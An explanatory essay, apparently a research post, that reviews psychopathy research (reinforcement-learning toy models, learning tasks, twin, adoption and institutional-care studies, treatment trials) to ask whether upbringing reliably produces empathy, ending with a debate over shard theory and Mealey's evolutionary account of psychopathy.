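If success means only not being a psychopath, human upbringing succeeds about 95% to 99% of the time in the countries studied. Surveys of households and workplaces leave out prisoners, but including them would make little difference. Even if one adult in a hundred were in prison and a fifth of those were psychopaths, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. A failure rate of one in five would require a far looser definition of psychopathy than researchers normally use. A rate of one in a thousand is harder to rule out, because the confidence interval for the strict estimate reaches zero.

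If the 1.2% figure held worldwide, there would be roughly 70 million adult psychopaths. Their existence would refute the claim that the human reward system gives everybody empathy, unless Larsen is right that psychopaths have empathy.

The other 95% to 99%, however, scored below a cutoff that psychologists chose to pick out extreme cases, which does not show that they are kind. On a continuum, many people just below the cutoff must care little more about others than those just above it.

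If Larsen is right, fewer people lack empathy than the surveys suggest, and perhaps hardly any do. That would be only partly good news for optimists, because many of the prisoners who score above 30 have still robbed or killed people. If they did so with their empathy intact, then a process that reliably gives people empathy does not reliably make them value the people they could harm.

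## Finding out what goes wrong in psychopathy

Most toddlers who make another child cry by snatching a toy dislike the crying, and in time they come to dislike the thought of making someone cry. Psychologists have two main ideas about why this might not happen in children who grow up callous. One is that another child's crying doesn't feel bad to them, so they don't learn to avoid causing it. The other is that they learn poorly from bad outcomes of every kind, including injuries to themselves, such as burnt fingers.

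If seeing someone cry never feels bad to a child, the child could be excellent at learning and still never come to care about other people, because the reward function doesn't respond to their distress. But if the problem is in learning, the reward function may be fine, and more consistent teaching might be enough.

### Two simulated children

A standard rule from reinforcement learning makes the difference between these ideas exact:

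V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is how good the child expects an action to be, and r is how good it turns out to be. The gap between them, r − V, is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that a single experience closes.

Suppose three children have found toys lying around and learned that grabbing one is worth +4. They then start grabbing toys from a playmate, who cries every time. To an ordinary child the crying is worth −10, so r is 4 − 10 = −6. To an indifferent child it is worth only −1, so r is +3. These two children have a learning rate of 0.5. A slow child minds the crying as much as the ordinary child does, but has a learning rate of only 0.1 for outcomes that are worse than expected. Each child keeps grabbing as long as V is above zero.

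| Grabs so far | V, ordinary child | V, indifferent child | V, slow child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | stopped | 3.25 | 2.10 |
| 3 | stopped | 3.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | stopped | 3.06 | 0.56 |
| 5 | stopped | 3.03 | −0.10 |

The ordinary child stops after one grab and the slow child after five. The indifferent child never stops, because V approaches +3. When the outcome is the same every time, r determines where V ends up and α determines only how fast it gets there.

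An experimenter could tell the indifferent child from the slow one by testing how quickly each learns from their own pain. Suppose the lid of the toy box snaps shut on each child's fingers, making the outcome −6 for all three children. The indifferent child now stops after one attempt, like the ordinary child, while the slow child again needs five.

A parent could also stop the indifferent child from grabbing toys by adding a punishment worth −10. But if the child learns one value for grabbing in front of the parent and another for grabbing alone, the punishment will lower only the first, and the child will stop grabbing only while the parent is there.

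The slow child's problem can also last if punishment is irregular. Suppose the playmate cries at every other grab and otherwise fails to notice, so that outcomes alternate between −6 and +4. The average outcome is −1, and an ordinary child stops at the first tears. But if the slow child learns from pleasant surprises at the normal rate of 0.5, V eventually swings between about 2.2 and 3.1, and the child keeps grabbing. If the playmate cried every time, the slow child would learn to stop, but the indifferent child would not unless someone made the tears matter to that child.

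### Distress as a punishment

The psychologist James Blair proposed in the 1990s that people have a violence inhibition mechanism. The idea came from studies of animals, many of which stop attacking when their opponent shows submission. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* describes the mechanism as having at least two stages. A child first perceives a sign of distress, such as a sad face, which then triggers a tendency to stop and withdraw.

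Learning then extends the reaction to new situations. Each time hitting makes someone cry, the child associates the unpleasant reaction with hitting, until the mere thought of hitting someone feels bad. According to *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents*, a review of treatments for badly behaved children, Blair attributes the sense that harming people is bad to this kind of learning. A child whose mechanism is weak, like the indifferent child in the simulation, could still learn that hitting is against the rules but wouldn't feel bad about it.

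Blair later built this idea into a broader theory, the integrated emotion systems model, which centers on the amygdala. This small region deep in each side of the brain helps link things with the good or bad outcomes that follow them. Another region, the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, helps people change their choices when those outcomes change. According to the model, the amygdala works poorly in psychopathy. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* notes that this should weaken learning from other people's fear and sadness, and from happy faces, which normally act as rewards.

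The later model is harder to classify than the earlier one. If the amygdala is poor at linking things with their outcomes, a person should also have trouble learning from monetary losses and electric shocks, so the model predicts some of the slow child's problems as well. This makes it easier to test, because experimenters can take money from participants more easily than they can arrange for someone to cry in front of them.

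### Attention to a goal

Joseph Newman, an American psychologist who worked with prisoners, doubted that psychopaths have any basic deficit in emotion. He explained psychopathy as a problem of attention, an account known as the response modulation hypothesis. In his view, psychopaths who are pursuing a goal fail to take in information unrelated to it, including signs that they should stop. A psychopathic mugger concentrating on a wallet may hardly notice the victim's fear, though he might react to it if he weren't focused on something else.

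In the update rule, the victim's distress would count towards r only when the learner was attending to it. During a robbery, such a person could seem just like the indifferent child, but they could seem ordinary in a laboratory when asked to look at frightened faces. Newman and colleagues reported a similar pattern for fear in 2010. Psychopathic prisoners under threat startled normally when their task made them attend to it, but startled less than others when their task was about something else.

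### Learning from losses

In the passive avoidance task, numbers appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant decides whether to press a key. In the version that Blair and colleagues used in 2004, pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Nothing happened if the participant did not press. Each number appeared ten times, so participants could learn which ones not to press for.

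Psychopathic offenders pressed for the losing numbers more often than other offenders did. Larger losses did not make them more careful, although they learned about the winning numbers as well as the other offenders. This looks like a specific weakness in learning from punishment, which seems to support the idea of the slow child.

De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, used the same task with a more informative comparison. All 45 offenders had convictions for serious violence and a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder, but only 17 scored 25 or more on Hare's checklist. By comparing these 17 with the other 28, the researchers could separate the effects of psychopathy from those of a violent, antisocial life. Both groups tended to press for losing numbers more often than 21 men with no criminal record, though this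 difference just missed statistical significance. The psychopathic offenders did no worse than the other offenders.

De Brito and colleagues also tested reversal learning. Participants learned which image in each pair to choose, and then the experimenters swapped the right and wrong answers without warning. For one pair the feedback was always accurate, while for another it was misleading a fifth of the time. All three groups learned the original answers about equally well. After the swap, with the less reliable feedback, the men with no criminal record averaged 4.3 errors before they mastered the new answer, compared with 8.1 for psychopathic offenders and 10.5 for the other offenders.

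An earlier study with the same task found that psychopathic offenders did worse than other offenders, and the later comparison of 17 men with 28 could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if poor reversal learning caused callousness, it would be odd for violent men with far lower psychopathy scores to do at least as badly. *Fronto-temporal white matter connectivity predicts reversal learning errors* lists similar problems in people with drug addictions and attention disorders, most of whom are not callous. Poor reversal learning may help explain why people keep committing crimes that land them in prison without explaining why they don't care about their victims.

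### Fitting the update rule to people

People may make errors because they care little about a loss or because they learn slowly from it, and an error count doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers can separate these causes by finding which learning rate and which impact of outcomes best reproduce each person's choices. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, did this with Japanese students, who could win or lose ten yen at a time by pressing a key or refraining. Their model added to the rule above a number for how strongly outcomes affected a person, and it used separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected.

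In the first experiment, 21 students with high scores for callous and manipulative traits made no more errors than 22 with low scores. The impact of outcomes did not differ between the groups either. But the high scorers learned more slowly when they expected a loss and escaped it, with a learning rate of 0.33 against 0.49. Oddly, they learned from actual losses about as fast as the others. In a second experiment with 55 students, the effect appeared only among those who were not very impulsive. With so many learning rates and combinations of traits to check, some differences would turn up by chance.

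Results from offenders are more suggestive. Most people hesitate when they see a signal of something unpleasant, even if hesitating does them no good. Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, found that more psychopathic men hesitated less at such signals. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior*, a 2023 review, also concludes that callous traits are associated mostly with trouble learning from punishments and losses, and much less with trouble learning from rewards.

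All of these tasks punish people with losses of their own, so they can show that a child is slow to learn but not that the child is indifferent to other people's losses. *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (Lockwood, Apps and colleagues, 2016) came closer to testing concern for others. Its volunteers, who were not offenders, learned by trial and error which symbols were more likely to pay out. The winnings went sometimes to the volunteer, sometimes to another person and sometimes to nobody. People learned to win money for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. Those who described themselves as more empathic learned faster for others. Activity in one region near the front of the brain tracked prediction errors specifically when the money was for somebody else.

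If another person's winnings were worth nothing to a learner, r would always be zero and there would be nothing to learn. So the volunteers must have registered a stranger's gain as good to some extent, even if only because the experimenter had asked them to try. The link with empathy is less certain. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, more empathic teenagers chose better for others but had lower learning rates. These findings may be compatible, because someone who overreacts to each outcome chooses badly when luck plays a large part. So a learning rate does not measure how much someone cares. *Dissociating social reward learning and behavior in alcohol use disorder* found in two samples that a single learning rate for rewards to oneself, to others and to nobody fitted people's choices best, and that how well people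 learned for others did not predict how generously they behaved. The bias towards oneself may also depend on the stakes, since people can learn very well to protect a stranger from physical harm.

Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, compared social with non-social learning in 86 Dutch adults from the general population. Over 160 rounds, participants bet on whether a card would be blue or green. They could base their bets on which colour had been winning or on the sometimes misleading advice of a man in a video. The odds and the adviser's honesty changed at different times. People with more psychopathic traits did worse when the adviser's honesty was changing rapidly, with a correlation of −0.24. When the odds were changing rapidly, the correlation was −0.12 and could have been due to chance.

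This fits a problem specific to social information better than a general one, but the two correlations are too similar to show a real difference. Psychopathic traits also did not affect how often people took the advice. The task involved working out whether someone was lying about a card, which is very different from caring that someone is in pain.

### Empathy on request

Some of the best evidence about how psychopathic people respond to others' pain comes from a 2013 experiment in the Netherlands by Harma Meffert and colleagues, who scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. The men watched videos of two hands interacting, such as one stroking or hurting the other. Later the researchers did similar things to the men's own hands to find out which brain regions responded when they felt the touch themselves. During the videos, these regions responded less in the offenders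 than in the other men.

The researchers then showed the videos again and asked the men to empathize with the people in them. The difference between the groups shrank sharply. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2013) that it had "almost entirely disappeared". This suggests that the offenders could respond to another person's pain but did not do so without being asked.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* reports that psychopathic people could strengthen a wide range of emotional responses when asked to try. The paper says that psychopaths seldom have such feelings in daily life, but distinguishes this from being unable to have them. It describes the results as consistent with Newman's theory, since the request made emotion the main task.

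A similar difference shows up in a task that involves neither pain nor a scanner. In 2018, Drayton and colleagues showed 106 male prisoners a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, and asked the men how many dots they themselves could see. Most people answer more slowly if the figure can see a different number, because they automatically take its point of view into account. The higher a prisoner's psychopathy score, the less the mismatch slowed him down. But when the men had to report how many dots the figure could see, those with high scores were no more distracted by their own point of view than the others.

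However, someone who tries to imagine another person's pain when asked may activate the same brain regions without finding that pain unpleasant. The men in Meffert's study also knew what the researchers wanted. Neither the video task nor the dot task tested whether the response makes the men less willing to cause such pain, which is what matters for learning.

### Knowing what is wrong

If psychopaths failed to learn moral rules, that would suggest a broad failure of learning. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined the available studies in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* In some studies, people judged dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Others examined how people reasoned about right and wrong. Psychopathic traits had only a small association with people's answers, so many highly psychopathic people judge such cases much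 as others do.

We would expect this of the indifferent child, who can learn from parents and teachers that hitting is wrong without minding when it hurts someone. But a small association doesn't prove normal moral understanding, since a prisoner may know which answer sounds best. Moral dilemmas are also a poor test of whether someone cares about others, because deeply caring people disagree about how to resolve them.

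*Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* found a related mismatch between what psychopathic criminals reported and how their bodies reacted. They saw certain faces just before something unpleasant happened. Most people soon start to sweat slightly when they see such a face. The men with the highest psychopathy scores showed little or no reaction, and the emotional traits accounted for most of the effect. Yet the men whose bodies reacted least still rated these faces as more unpleasant than the others. They had apparently learned which faces came before something unpleasant, or at least what to say about them, without the usual fear.

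The men lacked fear of their own discomfort, which counts against the idea that psychopaths are only less responsive to other people's distress. But *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* found strong bodily reactions in psychopaths with little anxiety, the group that most resembles the traditional picture of a cold and fearless psychopath. The more anxious psychopaths reacted weakly.

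### How much the brain scans can support

The same study found larger amygdala responses in psychopaths than in others, the opposite of what Blair's later model predicts. Scans of violent offenders watching violence have also shown stronger responses in several regions associated with emotion. *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents* reports that an early study of frightened faces found no difference in the amygdala.

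Small samples are part of the problem. *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy* compared 11 imprisoned psychopaths with 18 other people and found no overall difference in task performance, but reported several differences in brain activity, including a weaker response in the amygdala. Researchers who look at many brain regions are likely to find some difference by chance. If there were no real differences, 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Pauli and Lockwood (2022), in *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*, cite a meta-analysis of 134 MRI studies of psychopathy that identified low reliability as a problem.

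The Canadian researchers Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava have argued that reviews make this evidence look more consistent than it is. They published *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* in 2021 with Larsen, the critic of the diagnosis itself, and another colleague. They collected studies of brain structure in people assessed with Hare's checklist, then checked which of their findings later reviews had cited. Findings of no difference made up a much smaller share of what the reviews cited than of what the original studies had reported. They concluded that nobody should use this literature to draw conclusions about psychopaths' brains until researchers correct the bias.

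Pauli and Lockwood describe a more encouraging result, in which a computer program used grey matter volume to distinguish men with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy from healthy men with 80% accuracy. But such a program uses any detectable difference between the groups, including differences in age or background. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the men with psychopathy responded weakly to distress.

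This criticism most weakens the claim that psychopaths have a faulty amygdala, and so the strict form of Blair's later model. His original idea was about what people feel and learn, so it does not depend on the amygdala. The idea of a general learning problem has better behavioural support, but the problem also appears in violent men who are not psychopaths and barely appears in callous students. It therefore explains persistent crime better than a lack of concern.

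The evidence best fits a weaker version of the missing-signal diagnosis, in which other people's distress can feel bad to psychopaths but usually doesn't register while they are pursuing something else. This version is consistent with the experiments with instructions and with psychopaths' near-normal moral judgments. The dot and startle-reflex experiments also support it, and neither relies on brain scans. The support is still modest, because these experiments did not test whether attending to a victim's distress would teach a psychopathic person to avoid causing it.

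If this diagnosis is right, even a good general learner won't come to care about others unless its reward function, r, responds to their distress when there is something to learn from it. That would fit Byrnes's view that decency depends on an innate reward, though the response to distress may be partly learned. In three studies in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, people watched a stranger react with more or less empathy to someone else's pain, and their own empathy shifted in the same direction. So experience can change r as well as V. A callous adult might have been born with a weak response to other people's distress, or might have lost a normal one among people who ignored distress.

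## Separating inheritance from upbringing

When an aggressive father has an aggressive son, the son may have inherited the aggression, learned it from him, or both. Most parents provide both genes and upbringing, so researchers can't tell from ordinary families which of the two makes a child callous. They therefore study cases in which the two can be separated, such as adoption. Most of this work concerns callous-unemotional traits (little guilt, little empathy and shallow feeling), the childhood counterpart of psychopathy's emotional side.

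### Comparing twins

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more closely than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

Twin researchers divide the differences among children into three parts. Heritability, written h², is the share that goes with genetic differences. Another share, c², comes from surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents' income. The rest, e², comes from experiences that only one twin has and from errors of measurement. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

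r_MZ = h² + c²

r_DZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives

h² ≈ 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) analysed 8,958 pairs of twins from England and Wales. The twins' mothers answered seven questions about each child, including whether the child was considerate and felt guilty after doing wrong. At age seven, the scores correlated at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, so heritability (h²), the share of variation attributed to genetic differences, is about 2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.60. That leaves 0.05 for the environment the twins shared and 0.35 for everything else.

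The formula assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect callousness. It also counts effects that genes have through other people's reactions as genetic. Suppose a boy inherits a lack of fear and ignores his parents when they tell him off. They start shouting, and years of shouting make him callous. His identical twin would probably provoke the same shouting, so a twin study would attribute the callousness to genes, although calmer parents might have prevented it.

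Mothers may also misjudge how alike their twins are. Essi Viding and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005) by using teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of twins. They selected children with unusually high scores for callousness, roughly the top tenth if scores follow a bell curve, and measured how far the other twin's score fell back towards the average. The less it falls back in identical twins compared with fraternal twins, the stronger the genetic influence. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports that the study found a heritability of 67% for high callousness, but adds that results for children under 13 have been more mixed than those for adolescents and adults.

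Viding and colleagues also divided badly behaved children into those who were callous and those who were not. In the callous group, genes had an extremely strong influence on bad behaviour and shared environment had none. In the other group, both had a moderate influence. So two seven-year-olds who hit their classmates equally often may do so for different reasons, and a better home might do more to help the child who is not callous.

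### Why a heritable trait can still change

Genes give almost everyone two feet, but they explain hardly any of the differences in how many feet people have, because most people with only one lost the other through an accident or illness. The heritability of the number of feet is therefore close to zero. Conversely, when a country starts feeding all its children properly, the better diet makes them taller, yet the heritability of height may rise because differences in diet now explain little of the variation.

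If a new school programme halved every child's callousness score, the correlations between twins and the heritability of 60% would stay the same, even though far fewer children would score above any fixed cut-off. Heritability therefore can't show how many children a better upbringing would help. It also can't explain why most children care about others, because it measures only the differences between children.

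How children rank against each other also changes as they grow up. In Takahashi and colleagues' study, scores at seven and sixteen correlated at only 0.31. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in children's underlying starting level and 43.6% of the differences in how they changed, and the two sets of genetic influences hardly overlapped. Genetic influences that had not appeared at any earlier age accounted for 36% of the differences at sixteen. Some genes may matter only once the adolescent brain matures or a teenager encounters a new environment.

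Estimates of the shared environment's influence are less certain than these exact percentages suggest, because they depend heavily on how a stable trait is defined. Takahashi and colleagues found that the shared environment made no significant contribution to the starting level. Bright, Rayner and colleagues (2025), in *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours*, used the same group of twins but combined ratings from different ages and reporters into a single score for stable callousness. The shared environment then explained 77% of the differences in that score. This result came mainly from parents' reports, perhaps because some parents consistently describe both their children generously.

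### Looking for the genes

Researchers can also search people's DNA for the genetic differences that twin studies imply. *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large search of this kind for psychopathy, using questionnaire scores from up to 10,558 people. Common genetic variants together explained 12% to 14% of the differences in scores, but no single location in the genome was clearly linked to them. Any genetic basis for psychopathy must therefore consist mostly of many small effects.

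The figure is far below the twin estimates. Geneticists call such gaps missing heritability, and *Will genomics revolutionise research on gene–environment interplay?* describes similar ones for other behaviour problems. The gaps arise partly because these methods detect only common variants. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability. The two methods were also applied to different people here. Tubbs and colleagues studied adults who described themselves, many of whom had mood disorders, while the twin studies relied on adults describing children.

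Predicting callousness in a particular child from DNA is harder still, and nobody can do it yet. Bright and colleagues calculated a genetic score for each fraternal twin, using results from a study of rule-breaking and impulsive behaviour in more than a million people. On average, the score explained 1.4% of the differences in conduct problems and 0.4% of those in callousness. It was designed for other traits, so a better one may follow.

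### Children whose birth mothers did not raise them

Adoption separates the two influences more directly. In 2016, Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 American children who had joined their adoptive families at a median age of two days. A few months after giving birth, the biological mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour, and the researchers built a measure from the ten most serious items. When the children were 27 months old, their adoptive mothers rated their callous behaviour, such as showing no guilt.

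Toddlers were more callous when their birth mothers, who had not raised them, had a more serious antisocial record. A difference of one standard deviation in the mother's record went with a difference of 0.16 standard deviations in the child's callousness score. The mother's record did not predict defiance or poor attention.

The researchers had also filmed the adoptive mothers and children tidying up toys for three minutes when the children were 18 months old. They counted the mothers' remarks such as "good job" and "thanks for picking that up". Children who heard more of this praise were less callous nine months later, with an effect of −0.19. This held after the researchers accounted for how callous the children were at 18 months, which makes it less likely that pleasant toddlers had drawn more praise from their mothers.

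Praise also weakened the inherited link. The effect of the birth mother's record was 0.24 where adoptive mothers gave little praise and 0.01, or practically nothing, where they gave a lot. If Hyde and colleagues had studied only the homes with a lot of praise, they would have found no sign of inherited callousness.

These effects are small, and three minutes of tidying is a small sample of a childhood. Only 334 of the families were in the group that the researchers filmed. Few of the toddlers had serious problems, and the adoptive families tended to be rich, with typical incomes above $100,000. Birth mothers also carry the child, so the effects of drinking or illness in pregnancy could be mistaken for a genetic influence, though the researchers adjusted for a measure of complications around birth. In most families, the children at greatest genetic risk live with the parents who passed on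 that risk, and those parents may find it harder to encourage them patiently.

A companion study, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), looked at what the children might have inherited. Fearless birth mothers had children who were fearless first and callous later, and warm adoptive parenting weakened this path. Birth mothers who took little interest in closeness to others also had more callous children, through a path that did not involve fearlessness. We would expect roughly this pattern if both explanations in the previous section, poor learning from bad outcomes and indifference to other people, apply to some children.

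Twin studies of parenting are less consistent. The 2025 *Annual Research Review* on early conduct problems describes a study in which the identical twin who received harsher or colder parenting was more callous. Genes can't explain a difference between identical twins, but parents may have been reacting to a difference that was already there. Takahashi and colleagues note that an earlier study followed twins over time, allowed for such differences, and found no effect of harsh parenting. Among the 1,842 adult twins in *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences*, those who remembered worse parenting were more manipulative, erratic and antisocial, but not more callous.

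### Children who had almost no upbringing

All these families offered at least an ordinary home. By contrast, children in Romania's state institutions under Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship had little food, poor hygiene and hardly any individual attention.

The only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions began in Bucharest in 2001. Researchers assigned 68 children to trained and supported foster parents, at an average age of 22 months, and another 68 to the usual care. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports how callous 95 of the 136 were at about age twelve. The children from institutions were more callous than 50 local children who had never lived in one. Boys assigned to foster care were less callous than boys assigned to the usual care.

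*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of such research, reports that when boys and girls were considered together, average callousness did not differ significantly between children in foster care and those in usual care. But children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high callousness. Foster care may have prevented high callousness in some children without making typical children much kinder. Or the cut-off may have exaggerated a modest difference, which is a real risk with only 95 children.

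*Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* explains that the researchers had a policy of not interfering when children in usual care left the institutions, so by age twelve many of them were living with families too. This would have made foster care look less effective than it was.

Boys benefited when their foster parents responded to their distress, but general warmth did not explain the benefit. Perhaps a child who gets help when he cries learns that crying matters. However, Humphreys and colleagues did not randomize how responsive the foster parents were, so boys who were easier to comfort may have made their foster parents look more responsive.

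The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania after Ceaușescu's regime fell, along with 52 adoptees born in Britain. How long a child had spent in an institution depended largely on when the regime fell, which makes the study close to a natural experiment. In *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012) compared the most callous fifth of the adolescents with the rest. The callous group had not spent significantly longer in institutions, but with a p-value of 0.08 and so few children, the study could easily have missed a real effect. By parents' reports, 19 of the 22 most callous adolescents did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for serious and persistent misbehaviour. Stable adoptive homes may have prevented such misbehaviour without making these adolescents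 care more about others.

*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports on the adoptees in their early twenties. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were much like the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer often still had poor attention, symptoms resembling autism, and an odd readiness to approach strangers, though about a fifth of them had been free of problems at every assessment. The researchers did not track callousness into adulthood. Still, severe neglect did not turn most of these children into psychopaths, and its most characteristic social effect was over-friendliness.

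### Injuries to the young brain

Early brain damage can impair a child's ability to learn values. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. One had been run over by a vehicle, and the other had had a tumour removed. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally. Yet both lied and stole, showed little guilt, and did not improve when their parents or professionals tried to correct them.

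People who suffer similar damage as adults also make reckless decisions, but they can usually still reason about right and wrong. These two reasoned about moral problems like much younger children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. This suggests that the region matters more for acquiring moral understanding than for keeping it.

Two people are a very small sample, and researchers noticed them because they behaved badly. Children with similar injuries who grew up kind would have been less likely to see a specialist. Taber-Thomas and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2014 by comparing a small group of patients injured while growing up with others injured as adults. The researchers asked them whether it would be acceptable to break a rule or hurt someone for one's own benefit. The patients with early injuries said yes more often than healthy people did, while those with later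 injuries rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people.

People with psychopathy also tended to approve of the selfish acts. This can be reconciled with the finding that psychopathic people judge moral dilemmas much as others do, because the usual dilemmas involve harming one person to save several, and a selfish person gains nothing from either answer.

These cases show that a loving home is not enough if the brain can't use what the home offers, but they don't show which part of the process failed. The damaged region helps people learn from changing outcomes, so these patients may have found distress unpleasant but been unable to learn from it.

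### Trying to change callous children

Evidence from treatment suggests that callousness is not simply fixed. The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes some of the most violent boys from the state's juvenile prisons. Staff rate each boy's behaviour and quickly reward good conduct with privileges, instead of relying on increasingly harsh punishment. In 2006, Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared 56 boys treated at Mendota with 85 who had stayed in ordinary juvenile custody, all with high scores on a youth version of Hare's checklist. Within two years of release, the boys from ordinary custody were more than twice as likely as the Mendota boys to have committed another violent offence.

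The boys were not assigned at random, so those sent to Mendota may have been easier to help in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. Some of the researchers also worked there. They measured violence, which a boy might give up because he had learned that good behaviour is rewarded, without any change in his values.

Parent training shows a similar pattern in younger children. In 2005, David Hawes and Mark Dadds studied 56 boys aged four to eight with serious behaviour problems, whose parents took a ten-week course. The callous boys seemed to respond about as well as the others when their parents rewarded good behaviour, but less well to time-out (having to sit alone after misbehaving), which also upset them less. The study had no untreated group, so some of the boys might have improved anyway, but the result fits the evidence that callous people have more trouble learning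 from punishment than from reward.

Changing what children feel has proved harder. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* describes a trial in which teenagers in foster care took a six-week compassion course. Afterward, their self-reported callousness was no lower than that of teenagers still on the waiting list. In 2022, Thøgersen and colleagues reported that adolescents treated for conduct problems behaved better, but their callousness changed little. These adolescents may resemble the indifferent child in the previous section's simulation. Punishment could stop that child from grabbing toys, but it didn't make the child care about another child's tears.

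### Is shard theory a blank-slate view?

Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory because values are partly heritable. Miller argued more broadly that the theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate, since it holds that people inherit a few crude rewards and learn everything else. But *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports, from an analysis of all published twin studies, that behavioural traits are about 50% heritable on average. Miller added that heritability tends to rise with age, when it should fall if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and upbringing then took over.

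The charge surprised Pope. He roughly guessed that genes account for about half of the differences in people's values, and he saw shard theory as explaining how genes produce those differences. He thought the theory ruled out only extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes gave a hypothetical example in which Alice has an inborn reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but grows up without hearing any. She isn't authoritarian as a child, but as an adult she meets more people, reads more widely, and comes across authoritarian ideas that resonate with her. Her identical twin, living elsewhere, would tend to reach the same views. Heritability would therefore rise with age even though both women had learned their politics. Byrnes also pointed out that the reward function itself changes without learning, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

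The same reasoning applies to callousness. One simulated child in the previous section minded a playmate's crying ten times as much as another did. If that difference were inherited and all the children had similar playmates, callousness would be highly heritable even though no gene encoded the idea of harming someone. An inherited difference in learning rate could have a similar effect. So high heritability doesn't refute shard theory, but it doesn't support it either, because elaborate inborn moral mechanisms would produce the same correlations between twins. The argument from age has little bearing on callousness, because its heritability did not rise steadily between ages seven and sixteen in Takahashi and colleagues' study of twins.

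Miller had a stronger argument about evolution. Turner had claimed that genes can't locate a learned concept, such as death, to attach a fear to it. Miller replied that genes only have to start a process of development that reliably produces the right result under normal conditions. Lungs need air to grow properly, but they don't learn their structure from it. Turner agreed that evolution could favour genes that develop into minds that care more about their own group, for example. He denied only that genes could build a circuit that responds exactly when someone thinks about death.

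By this point the two sides were closer than the phrase "blank slate" suggests. They still disagreed about how much the genes have to specify. Byrnes, who shares much of shard theory's picture of the brain, would not call the inborn rewards crude. He guessed that describing them would take thousands of lines of computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. Thousands of lines is far too much for a blank slate, but programmers could write that much if they knew what to put in it.

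### Psychopathy as a strategy

In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that callousness is, for some people, an evolved strategy rather than a defect. In a population of trusting people, someone who feels no guilt can cheat often and benefit from it. As cheats become more common, others grow wary and cheating becomes less rewarding. Natural selection could therefore maintain a small minority of cheats indefinitely.

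Suppose honest people have two surviving children on average, while cheats have 2.5 when they are extremely rare and 0.25 fewer for every percentage point of the population they make up. If 1% of people are cheats, they average 2.25 children and their share grows. If 5% are, they average 1.25 and their share shrinks. It settles at 2%, where cheats also average two children.

Mealey thought that one group of psychopaths were callous mainly because of their genes and would appear at a low rate in every society. She thought a second group turned to cheating because of harsh circumstances, so their numbers should vary with those circumstances. Her theory is compatible with both the twin studies and the Bucharest trial, so it is hard to refute with either.

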